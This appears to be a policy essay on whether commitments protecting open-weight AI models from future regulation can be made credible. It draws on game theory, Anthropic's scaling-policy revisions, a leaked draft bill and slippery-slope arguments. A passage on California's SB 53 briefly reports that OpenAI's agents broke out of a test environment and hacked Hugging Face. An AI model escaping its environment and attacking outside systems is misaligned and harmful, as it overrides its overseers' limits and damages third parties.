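| Judicial review under *Loper Bright* | Agencies, on the meaning of the law | Congress, or a higher court | Judges largely accept the agency's technical findings |
| Antitrust safe harbor | Laboratories that accept the deal | Congress, or a laboratory that leaves | Regulators remain free to restrict open models |
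| First Amendment | Congress, agencies and the states | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment | Weights may not be speech, and courts allow some limits on speech |
| Treaty | The countries that join | Congress in domestic law, or a government that withdraws | Domestic developers usually cannot enforce it |

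## What could make the promise hold without legal force?

Each of the legal devices can be undone, so developers would also want to know whether a regulator has its own reasons to keep the promise. One possible reason is reputation. In the earlier investment example, the regulator judged a single model and gained 15 by restricting it after the developer had invested. A regulator that judges a new model every year may later lose more than 15 if developers stop trusting it.

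### How much the future has to count

Suppose developers invest every year until the regulator breaks the promise, and then never again. A regulator that keeps the promise gains 20 every year, while one that breaks it gains 35 in the first year and 0 in every later year.

Let δ be the weight that the regulator gives to next year's gains. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 20 next year is worth 18 to it now. Keeping the promise indefinitely is then worth

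20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20 / (1 − δ)

The regulator keeps the promise if this comes to at least 35. That requires 1 − δ to be at most 20/35, so δ must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. If δ is 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 200, far more than the 35 from breaking it.

The result depends on how harshly developers react. They are separate companies, and a start-up founded after the breach may take the risk. If they all come back after one year, the regulator loses only 20 for breaking its word, and δ must be at least 0.75 for that loss to outweigh the extra 15. A scare also raises the required δ. An official who counts every harm double for a year sees the release as a loss of 10 instead of a gain of 20, so restricting seems better by 45. Even if developers would never return, δ would then have to be at least 0.69.

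Turnover is a bigger problem. An official with a weight of 0.9 might have only a 40 per cent chance of still being in the job next year. If successors inherit no reputation, the official suffers for a breach only while still in office, so the effective weight falls to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Keeping the promise is then worth 20/0.64, or about 31, which is less than 35, so the promise fails even though the official is patient. It would hold if the chance of staying were at least about 48 per cent.

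More frequent decisions would help the promise hold. If the same official judged a model every six months, with the same gains from each decision, the official's chance of still being in office for the next one would be about 63 per cent, and the effective weight would rise to 0.6. That is enough to sustain the promise in an ordinary year, but not in a year with a scare.

A reputation that belonged to the agency would help more. Developers could judge the agency on its whole record, and if its officials cared about that record after they left, the weight would return to 0.9. Long-serving staff and published reasons for each decision might encourage officials to care. But a new president may see no value in the old record, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office.

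### What advocates can put at stake

Safety advocates can show developers that they mean what they say, though they cannot give an official a reason to stay patient. Words alone are weak evidence, because an advocate who planned to tighten the threshold later would say the same things. A better signal is an action that would set back an insincere advocate more than a sincere one.

An advocacy group could deposit, say, $5 million with a third party. If the group ever supported restricting a model that falls below its published criteria, the money would go to a foundation that funds open models. A sincere group might put its chance of losing the deposit at 5 per cent, for an expected cost of $250,000, while a group that intends to seek tighter restrictions might put it at 80 per cent, for an expected cost of $4 million. If developers' trust is worth $1 million to either group, only the sincere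 one will make the deposit.

The deposit works only if the third party can recognise a breach, so the pledge needs measurable criteria and an end date. The group might pledge to oppose, until the end of 2028, restrictions on any open model that raises beginners' success on a named set of laboratory tasks by less than 10 percentage points. With an end date, developers know how long they can rely on the pledge. They also have more reason to believe it, because few careful people would commit to one test indefinitely.

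A safety group that opposed restrictions would also have to spend money and lose goodwill fighting bills that its allies and donors may like. An insincere group would lose even more, because it would be helping to defeat a bill it wanted.

A group can also name a particular model and argue publicly that its developer should release the weights. If someone later misuses the model, the group will share the blame. Developers can see this support now instead of waiting to see whether a pledge holds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly places more hope in a stand that an AI company takes today than in one it says it will take later.

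None of these signals controls an official. If a regulator restricts a model that falls below the group's criteria and the group objects, the group has kept its promise and gets to keep its deposit, but the developer in the example still loses 40. The group could instead agree to forfeit the money whenever anybody restricts such a model. That would act as insurance, but $5 million shared among 50 developers is only $100,000 each. It would also show the group's confidence in its forecast more than its sincerity, because whether a sincere or insincere group lost the money would depend mainly on what officials do.

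### Anthropic's promise to itself

An organisation can also publish rules for its own conduct and promise to follow them. Anthropic did this for its own models on 19 September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised caution instead of openness, but it could rewrite that promise, just as a regulator or an advocacy group could rewrite its own.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. It also promised to define ASL-4, including tests for warning signs, before training any ASL-3 model. In a footnote, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify a dangerous model of its own.

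By July 2026 the policy had been through nine versions. The main changes in Anthropic's own changelog and its public announcements were these:

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three; a general argument about danger in place of fixed tests |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
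| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No more commitment to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry; new public risk reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause; more power over outside reviews for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account |
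| May and July 2026 | 3.3 and 3.4 | Revised thresholds for biological weapons and automated research; full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Some of the early changes were small. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it then extended the interval to six months because rushed tests were worse. The extension was reasonable, but the company was still moving its own deadline after missing it.

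The dropped promise about ASL-4 attracted more criticism. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, saying it could not rule out that they were needed. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had not published the ASL-4 tests it had promised to define first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Lovely replied that the detailed warning-sign tests were still missing. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that changes needed the board's approval.

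Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every leading developer, so if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company will now delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk but has not yet done so itself.

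Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available by the time a long laboratory trial had finished. The US government had also become less interested in safety rules. Some of the security that higher levels seemed to require was more than any single company could achieve alone.

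Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a less obvious reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have forced a pause that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed those thresholds, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Regulators of open models could face similar pressure, because a regulator who would suffer serious consequences for restricting a model has a reason to find it harmless.

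### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky says that the policy always allowed for revision and had an escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how that clause broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

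Many people had thought the policy was much firmer than that. In a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic objected that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another wrote that people had chosen careers partly because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

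People who took a job because of the pledge were in the same position as the developer who spends 60. They made a decision that was hard to reverse, and the company benefited from it before the terms changed.

Whether Anthropic acted in bad faith is harder to settle. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise. On his account, the rewrite corrected a mistake, but outsiders could not easily tell such a correction from a broken promise, as with the honest regulator. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic did break promises and should be trusted less for it, but that it was right to say so before the time came to pause. Williams and Freund were mostly negative at first and became more positive, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without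 adding the new risk reports.

Voluntary commitments can still have some effect. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards partly because its policy required them. In 2026 it kept those safeguards but dropped its promise of future ones that might have been very expensive. That is a bad sign for the promise about open models, which is easy for a safety advocate to make while most open models are harmless. The promise will be harder to keep when a capable open model approaches the threshold and the advocate has to defend its release.

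Turnover is only part of the explanation. Karnofsky helped develop the general idea of such policies in 2023 but joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after the company had made its commitments. But Amodei was chief executive throughout. A promise about open models would also have to survive changes of president and Congress.

### Companies that would fight for open weights

A policy can also last because people who benefit from it will defend it. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson examined why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped. Large programmes had created millions of beneficiaries who would notice a cut and could vote against it, while the taxpayers who would gain were scattered and would each save little. Newer programmes were easier to cut. Thatcher's government sharply reduced a British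 earnings-related pension that had started only in 1978 and had few pensioners to defend it.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) adds that beneficiaries defend a policy best when they have reorganised their businesses around it. After Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, the airlines rebuilt their route networks, Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares, and the reform lasted. In 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but hardly anyone had built a business on the absence of tax breaks. Later Congresses restored some of them and raised the rates.

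Open-weight models have many organised supporters. The industry letter of July 2026 had 32 signatories on its first day, including IBM, Cisco, Dell and Palantir, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

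Signing a letter takes little effort, however, and Patashnik's argument suggests asking what each signatory would lose. Nvidia also sells chips to closed developers. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position against open-model advocates. The article also notes that closed laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. The firmest defenders of open models are probably businesses that have adapted one to their own work and keep private data on their own machines. A business that rents an open model from a cloud company can switch to a closed one fairly easily.

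An official could also avoid a fight with these groups. Pierson found that politicians who want to cut a programme try to hide the cut, divide the beneficiaries or compensate them. A regulator could hide a tighter standard in technical guidance and divide the defenders by exempting every model already published. Businesses satisfied with their current model would then have little reason to defend another developer's next model.

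Two proposals by Hedlin, intended to produce safer American models, would also give open weights stronger defenders. Under the first, the government would promise to pay American developers on delivery for open models that met set performance and safety standards, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Under the second, it would favour secure American open models when buying for the agencies that benefit most from running and adapting their own models. Some open-weight developers struggle to raise money, and this income could help them survive. Agencies using the models would also benefit, and they could object from inside the government before a restriction took effect. But officials would write the safety standards, and a later Congress could stop funding new purchases.

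### What a later regulator cannot take back

The surest protection is release itself, because a later regulator cannot recall published weights, just as the American government could not recall encryption software. But officials can still make a released model much less useful. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). American companies would then have needed a licence to use those laboratories' models. In July 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Either measure would concern a bank's lawyers, even if a hobbyist running a copy at home might not notice it.

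Published weights also lose value as the technology advances. Outsiders can keep improving an old model with further training, but a developer with only 2026 weights in 2029 would probably be far behind. Publishing one model does not prevent regulators from restricting the next.

Doubts about the promise can make matters worse for safety advocates. A developer who expects a stricter threshold next year has a reason to publish a model's weights this year, perhaps before finishing its safety tests. A regulator who expects this has a reason to tighten the threshold sooner. Both would be acting sensibly, but the public would get hastier releases and restrictions.

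Foreign supply also limits a regulator, since restricting an American model prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable Chinese one. But this protection depends on decisions made in other countries. A foreign laboratory that has published its last three models can keep the weights of the fourth, and governments can act together. Hedlin argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both were developing advanced open models, because each would be giving up something similar. Such an agreement could reduce the danger from both countries' models, but it would also remove the foreign alternative that had made an American restriction pointless. An American developer's next release would again depend on how officials applied the standard.

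## Would it be wise to bind future regulators?

If supporters of open models found a legal way to make a promise binding on all future regulators, those regulators would be unable to correct it. A threshold written in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2029. Economists have studied this trade-off between commitment and flexibility since the 1980s, mostly in central banking.

### How tightly to bind an official

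Society can make a promise more believable by choosing an official who cares more about keeping it than the public does. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes this for central banks. A banker who especially dislikes inflation is less tempted to create it, so people expect less of it. But when a large shock hits the economy, such a banker holds inflation steady and lets employment swing too far. Rogoff therefore wants the banker to put a large but finite weight on inflation.

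The developer's example shows roughly what "large but finite" could mean for open models. Once the developer has invested, releasing the next model adds 15 in benefit and 30 in expected harm. An official who weighs benefits more than twice as heavily as harms will allow the release and keep the promise. But an official who weighs them more than four times as heavily will also allow it when expected harm is 60, and the public will lose. The right official would therefore weigh benefits between two and four times as heavily as harms. A confirmation hearing could not establish that a nominee falls in that range, and the next president may appoint someone else.

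Susanne Lohmann's 1992 article *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* adds an escape clause. The government appoints a banker like Rogoff's but can overrule them if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker does as they like. In a crisis it would be, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The penalty has to be above zero, or the banker has no real independence, but low enough that the government would accept it in a crisis.

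An alternative is to limit the official's choices, an approach analyzed in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006). The paper's main example is a person who knows they will be tempted to overspend but may also face real needs that nobody else can observe. Removing all choice would prevent overspending, but it would also prevent the person from responding to those needs. Under a condition that holds for many common distributions of need, the best arrangement is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. The minimum restricts only people who want to spend so much that temptation is a more likely explanation than need. The paper applies the same reasoning to spending caps for governments that value spending more than their citizens do.

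The trade-off exists only because outsiders cannot check whether extra spending is needed. If they could, a contract could allow it exactly when it was justified. Similarly, a capability test that developers and officials both accepted would make much of the argument about binding regulators unnecessary.

### An example in orders of magnitude

Suppose the best compute threshold for a given year depends on research that nobody has done yet. The threshold has a three-in-four chance of being 10^26 operations, a one-in-eight chance of being 10^24, and a one-in-eight chance of being 10^28. The average exponent is 26, and the standard deviation, s, is one order of magnitude. Society's loss is the square of the error in orders of magnitude, so an error of two causes four times the loss of an error of one.

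If Congress fixes the threshold at 10^26, the loss is 0 three times in four and 4 otherwise. The average loss is 1, which equals s².

A regulator with discretion sees the best value but sets the threshold too strictly by b orders of magnitude, losing b² every time. If b is 0.5, the threshold is about a third of what it should be and the loss is 0.25, so discretion is better than the fixed rule. If b is 1.5, the threshold is about a thirtieth of the best value and the loss is 2.25, so the fixed rule is better. Discretion is better whenever b is smaller than s, that is, when the regulator's bias does less damage than ignoring new evidence.

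Congress could also set a floor, below which the regulator may not lower the threshold, and leave the rest to the regulator.

| Arrangement | Average loss if b = 0.5 | Average loss if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at 10^26 | 1 | 1 |
| Full discretion | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Discretion with a floor at 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Discretion with a floor at 10^26 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

With the strongly biased regulator, the floor at 10^26 beats both the fixed rule and full discretion. When 10^26 is best, the regulator would like 10^24.5, but the floor keeps the threshold at 10^26. When 10^28 is best, the regulator raises the threshold to 10^26.5, which is still too low but better than leaving it at 10^26. The floor does harm only when 10^24 is best, and the fixed rule would have done the same harm.

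A mildly biased regulator needs a much lower floor. A floor at 10^24 prevents only the excess strictness in the worst case, while one at 10^26 would cause more than twice the loss of full discretion. Amador and colleagues similarly find that stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum. The FRONTIER Act's one-way clause sets the floor at 10^26, so it makes sense if its sponsors expect officials to be far too strict, but much less sense if they expect them to be nearly right.

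Safety advocates could object that officials may be too lenient. If lobbying led a regulator to set the threshold too high by 0.5, the floor at 10^26 would raise the average loss from 0.25 to 0.72, and only a ceiling would help. Advocates could also object to weighting lenient and strict errors equally, because a release can't be undone. If lenient errors are weighted four times as heavily, the floor at 10^26 does slightly worse than even the strongly biased regulator. But a floor at 10^24 still does better than full discretion, so this objection applies more to a high floor than to floors in general.

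### The safety case against a frozen number

These figures assume that Congress at least knows the average. But 10^26 may already be too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation these models took. A threshold that starts at 10^26 and can only rise would miss every model trained with less, however capable it was.

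On the forum LessWrong the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If dangerous abilities appear only in models trained with that much computation, the threshold still covers those models for now, but it will cover fewer as training becomes more efficient.

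In the example, suppose the average best threshold falls to 10^25 while the law still sets it at 10^26. The fixed rule's average loss doubles to 2. The floor at 10^26 does no better, because the strongly biased regulator would now like to go below it in every case, so the floor always binds. If the average best threshold fell by a little more than 1.1 orders of magnitude, society would be better off letting that regulator choose the threshold than keeping the fixed number.

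The choice of measure may also go out of date. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two of the leading laboratories were still working out what to measure in the month before the end of the Congress in which the FRONTIER Act was introduced. A law that lets officials adjust only a number of operations would prevent them from choosing a different measure.

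California's SB 53, a recent law, has already failed to cover a new kind of event. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead. Supporters of open models can answer that the legislature is still free to fix its own law. Members introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53 on 7 December, about three months after Pho's article, which is fast for a legislature but slow compared with the pace of AI.

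### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which gave safety advocates a chance to say what they thought of binding regulators. The draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

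The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The draft bill would also override state laws on frontier AI. A developer of open models might ask for similar protections.

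*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects objections from critics who argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. Charlie Bullock expected the evaluators, who could certify themselves, to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

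Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, another critic, said that a bill overriding state safety laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This objection matters most for the promise, because the power to update what counts as "safe" is also the power to restrict a model that developers had been told was harmless. An advocate can still consistently say that harmless models should be free and that officials must be able to stop dangerous ones.

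Anthropic first defended the draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said that it represented the company's June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". This was partly true, since going to court was one of the framework's optional safeguards, but the draft's choice of safeguards left officials little power. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had described the company's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

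After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said congressional offices had wanted to see the framework's ideas as legislative text, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody's opening bill contains everything they want, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would start with this one.

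On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Developers therefore could not have relied on his public statements about regulation even as a guide to what Anthropic was sending to Congress.

Some of the anger was about Anthropic's apparent self-interest and some was about weak audits, so the episode isn't a clean test of how advocates feel about commitment. A California bill, SB 27, is more direct evidence. The bill, which Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would limit the computation that companies spend on AI research and could cap how capable their models become. The government would decide how to adjust those limits. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill and says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier,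 for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He still sees that risk, but thinks AI is now advancing too fast to avoid it. He changed his mind honestly in response to new facts, but this kind of change worries supporters of open models, because an advocate who distrusted official discretion in 2025 was asking for more of it by the end of 2026.

### What it should cost to declare an emergency

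One compromise is to set a firm minimum with an exception for emergencies. Supporters of open models reply that the commitment would not bind officials who could easily invoke the exception, and the example supports their argument.

A rule could set a floor at 10^26 but let the strongly biased regulator go below it by declaring an emergency. We can measure the regulator's own dissatisfaction the same way as society's loss, as the squared distance from the threshold the regulator wants. When 10^26 is best, the regulator wants 10^24.5, so its dissatisfaction with the floor is 2.25. When 10^24 is best, it wants 10^22.5, so its dissatisfaction is 12.25.

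If declaring an emergency adds only 2 to the regulator's loss, the regulator will declare one in both situations, and society's average loss will return to 2.25, the same as with no floor. If declaring one adds 3, the regulator keeps to the floor when 10^26 is best and declares an emergency only when 10^24 is. The average loss then falls to 0.56, compared with 0.78 for a floor with no exception. If Congress also set a floor of 10^24 for emergencies, the average loss would fall to 0.28.

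These figures assume that the penalty for using the escape clause, such as damage to a career, harms only the official. If the penalty is hearings and paperwork that waste everybody's time, society loses too. A penalty of 3, incurred in one case out of eight, adds 0.38 to the average loss. The escape clause without a lower floor then has an average loss of 0.94, which is worse than having no exception, but the version with the lower floor is still better, at 0.66. Economists call such waste "money burning". Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two results of Amador and colleagues by showing that the best arrangement can include it.

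A penalty for using the escape clause that works in a calm year may be too low after an attack. If a scare raised the regulator's bias from 1.5 to 2, its loss under the floor would be 4 even when 10^26 was right, so it would willingly accept a penalty of 3 to escape. The penalty therefore has to be set for the bias officials will have when they are most likely to use the clause.

Leaving out the clause would not guarantee restraint, because frightened officials will look for some other power. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, criticised the federal government for doing this to an AI company. Whether or not the decision was justified, officials had improvised a heavy-handed response from powers that nobody had designed for frontier AI, and the company got no due process. A written emergency procedure might have been just as restrictive, but it would at least have given the company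 a hearing.

### Who should certify the emergency

The official who wants to restrict a model should not be the only person who decides whether there is an emergency. If declaring one takes only a signature, little would deter the official from doing it. A vote in Congress would be much harder to get, but perhaps too hard, since one chamber could block a justified restriction while a developer published the weights.

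A court is more independent, and Anthropic's critics did not show that judges are unsuitable. Congress could keep the court and tell it to weigh the harm from releasing a model against the harm from blocking it. Judges would still need time to understand technical evidence, some of it secret. An expert panel with security clearances, like the one that reviewed encryption policy in 1996, might decide faster.

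The panel would not have to be very accurate to reassure developers. In the earlier investment example, the next model has a one in five chance of being dangerous, and the developer invests if it sees at least an even chance of release. Suppose the official is an opportunist who tries to block every model. Without a panel, the developer expects no release and does not invest. If the official instead needs approval from a panel that agrees to a block in nine out of ten real emergencies and one out of ten false alarms, the chance of release rises to 74 per cent and the developer invests. The panel could also lean well towards caution, because the developer would still invest if the panel approved a block in as many as four out of ten false alarms.

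This would have a drawback for safety advocates too. The panel would miss a tenth of the real emergencies, so in one case out of fifty somebody would publish a dangerous model that the official had tried to stop. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the worst model could do, and many people would reject it if the harm could be an engineered epidemic.

A time limit could narrow the disagreement. An official might hold back a release for two weeks on their own authority, then need the panel's approval to continue. A delay that short would do a developer little harm. Congress would have to forbid the official from starting another two weeks on the same evidence. It could also make the official publish their reasons, or as much of them as is safe, whenever the panel refuses to extend a delay. An official with a record of refusals would find it harder to convince people that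 the next emergency was real.

If all the panel's members left with the president, a new president could appoint people who approved every request, and declaring an emergency would become very easy even though the law hadn't changed. Long, overlapping terms would slow this down, but they would also keep a panel chosen when people were complacent in place after the danger had grown.

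## If the promise cannot be made binding, should supporters of open models oppose any threshold?

Since no legal device fully secures the promise, supporters of open models could oppose every threshold, even one far above any existing model. Their argument is that the first rule, even if it did no harm itself, would make a second, stricter rule easier to pass.

Suppose Congress only asks developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to file a yearly report. The government then needs an office to read the reports, a register of developers, and legal definitions of terms such as "catastrophic risk". A later Congress that wants to restrict open weights can use all of this. A one-paragraph bill could tell the same office to start refusing those developers permission to release their weights.

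In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh studied how one decision can make another more likely. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an instalment of the article serialised on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a case from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 the vice-chairwoman of the local health commission said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission's main concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. She may well have been sincere, but she could not speak for later commissioners. Many people would also say that the ban was a good idea, so a slippery slope does not always lead to something worse.

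### Which slopes fit AI thresholds

Volokh's best-known example is gun registration. A government that wants to confiscate guns must first find them, and a register makes this much easier. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967, and when it banned many semi-automatic ones in 1991, the police could write to the registered owners.

The same can happen with AI even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose legislators think a licensing scheme for open models is worth 30 but would cost 40, including 25 to build the agency. They don't pass it. If the agency has already been built for a reporting law, licensing costs only 15 more, and the same legislators vote for it.

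The register itself would matter less for AI than for guns, because few companies can train a model above 10^26 operations and most of them announce their releases. Finding people who can judge a model is harder. California took a step towards this in 2026 with two laws on independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Once an auditing industry exists, a legislature can more easily require open-weight developers to hire an auditor. But auditors could also clear harmless models, and a government with no way to test models may have only crude options, such as banning all of them.

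Volokh also describes slopes driven by the need for enforcement, where people find a way round the first rule and legislators pass a second to stop them. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 required companies with popular AI generators to mark the images, video and audio they produce. In 2025, before those duties took effect, legislators extended the act to websites that offer model weights for download, as the National Law Review explains. From January 2027, such a site may not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required marks. A law about labelling will therefore affect where developers can publish weights. A threshold for dangerous models would create similar pressure, because people could evade it by downloading a foreign model. MacCarthy's proposal to make hosting sites enforce a ban is an early example of that pressure.

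Laws can also change opinions. Volokh argues that people often assume a law has good reasons behind it, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. If a statute treats models trained with more than 10^26 operations as potentially catastrophic, voters may come to see any large open model as dangerous, even though Congress meant the number as a rough guide. There is little sign of this so far, since the administration that scrapped Biden's threshold went on to encourage open weights.

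A first rule can shift political power too. If compliance costs drive small open developers out of business, fewer companies will be left to fight the next bill. Auditors, and closed laboratories that have already paid to comply, may support that bill.

The last of Volokh's mechanisms that fits AI, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, is that a compromise may collapse because it is too hard to administer. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the rule that obscenity is not protected speech, partly because judges found the test so difficult to apply. A capability threshold also needs a difficult judgement about each model. An overworked agency might replace it with a flat ban on models above some number of training operations, which could worry supporters of open models, or stop enforcing it, which could worry safety advocates.

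So far, governments have mostly created or abolished whole AI rules, so the popular picture of a slippery slope, in which a threshold drops a little each year, fits AI worst.

### Does the argument prove too much?

No legislature can bind its successors on food hygiene or aircraft safety either, so anyone who refused a rule for that reason alone would have to refuse every law. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who noted in 1985 that many slippery-slope claims are exaggerated and that this makes it easy for sophisticated people to sneer at all of them.

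A better argument for refusal has to show that an early rule makes a later ban more likely. Congress could ban open weights in 2029 whether or not it had passed a reporting rule in 2027. If the reporting rule raises the chance of a ban from 20 to 21 per cent, the added risk is hardly worth worrying about, but an increase to 40 per cent is a serious reason to refuse.

Supporters of open models can reply that they have more to lose than a restaurant does. A restaurant that inspectors wrongly close can reopen a month later, but a small laboratory that cannot publish for two years may never catch up. This is a good reason to take even a modest rise in the chance of a ban seriously, but it does not show that a threshold would cause such a rise.

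### If a crisis comes before a rule

Defeating one bill does not stop lawmakers from trying again. California's AB 412 would have made developers identify the copyrighted works they used for training. When the bill stalled in 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025) called the delay a significant victory. Eleven months later, Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) reported that lawmakers were considering the bill again. A year's delay is useful in a field that moves this fast, but opponents then have to defeat the bill again.

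Opposition can also produce a milder law, as it did when SB 53 followed the vetoed SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. This is good evidence for fighting a bad bill but weaker evidence for opposing every threshold, since the fight still ended with a threshold of 10^26 in state law.

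The larger risk is that Congress writes the first serious rule in the week after an attack. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew largely through its responses to emergencies, including the two World Wars and the Great Depression. In this pattern, known as the ratchet effect, some of the new powers ended with each crisis, but others remained, and people became more used to a large government.

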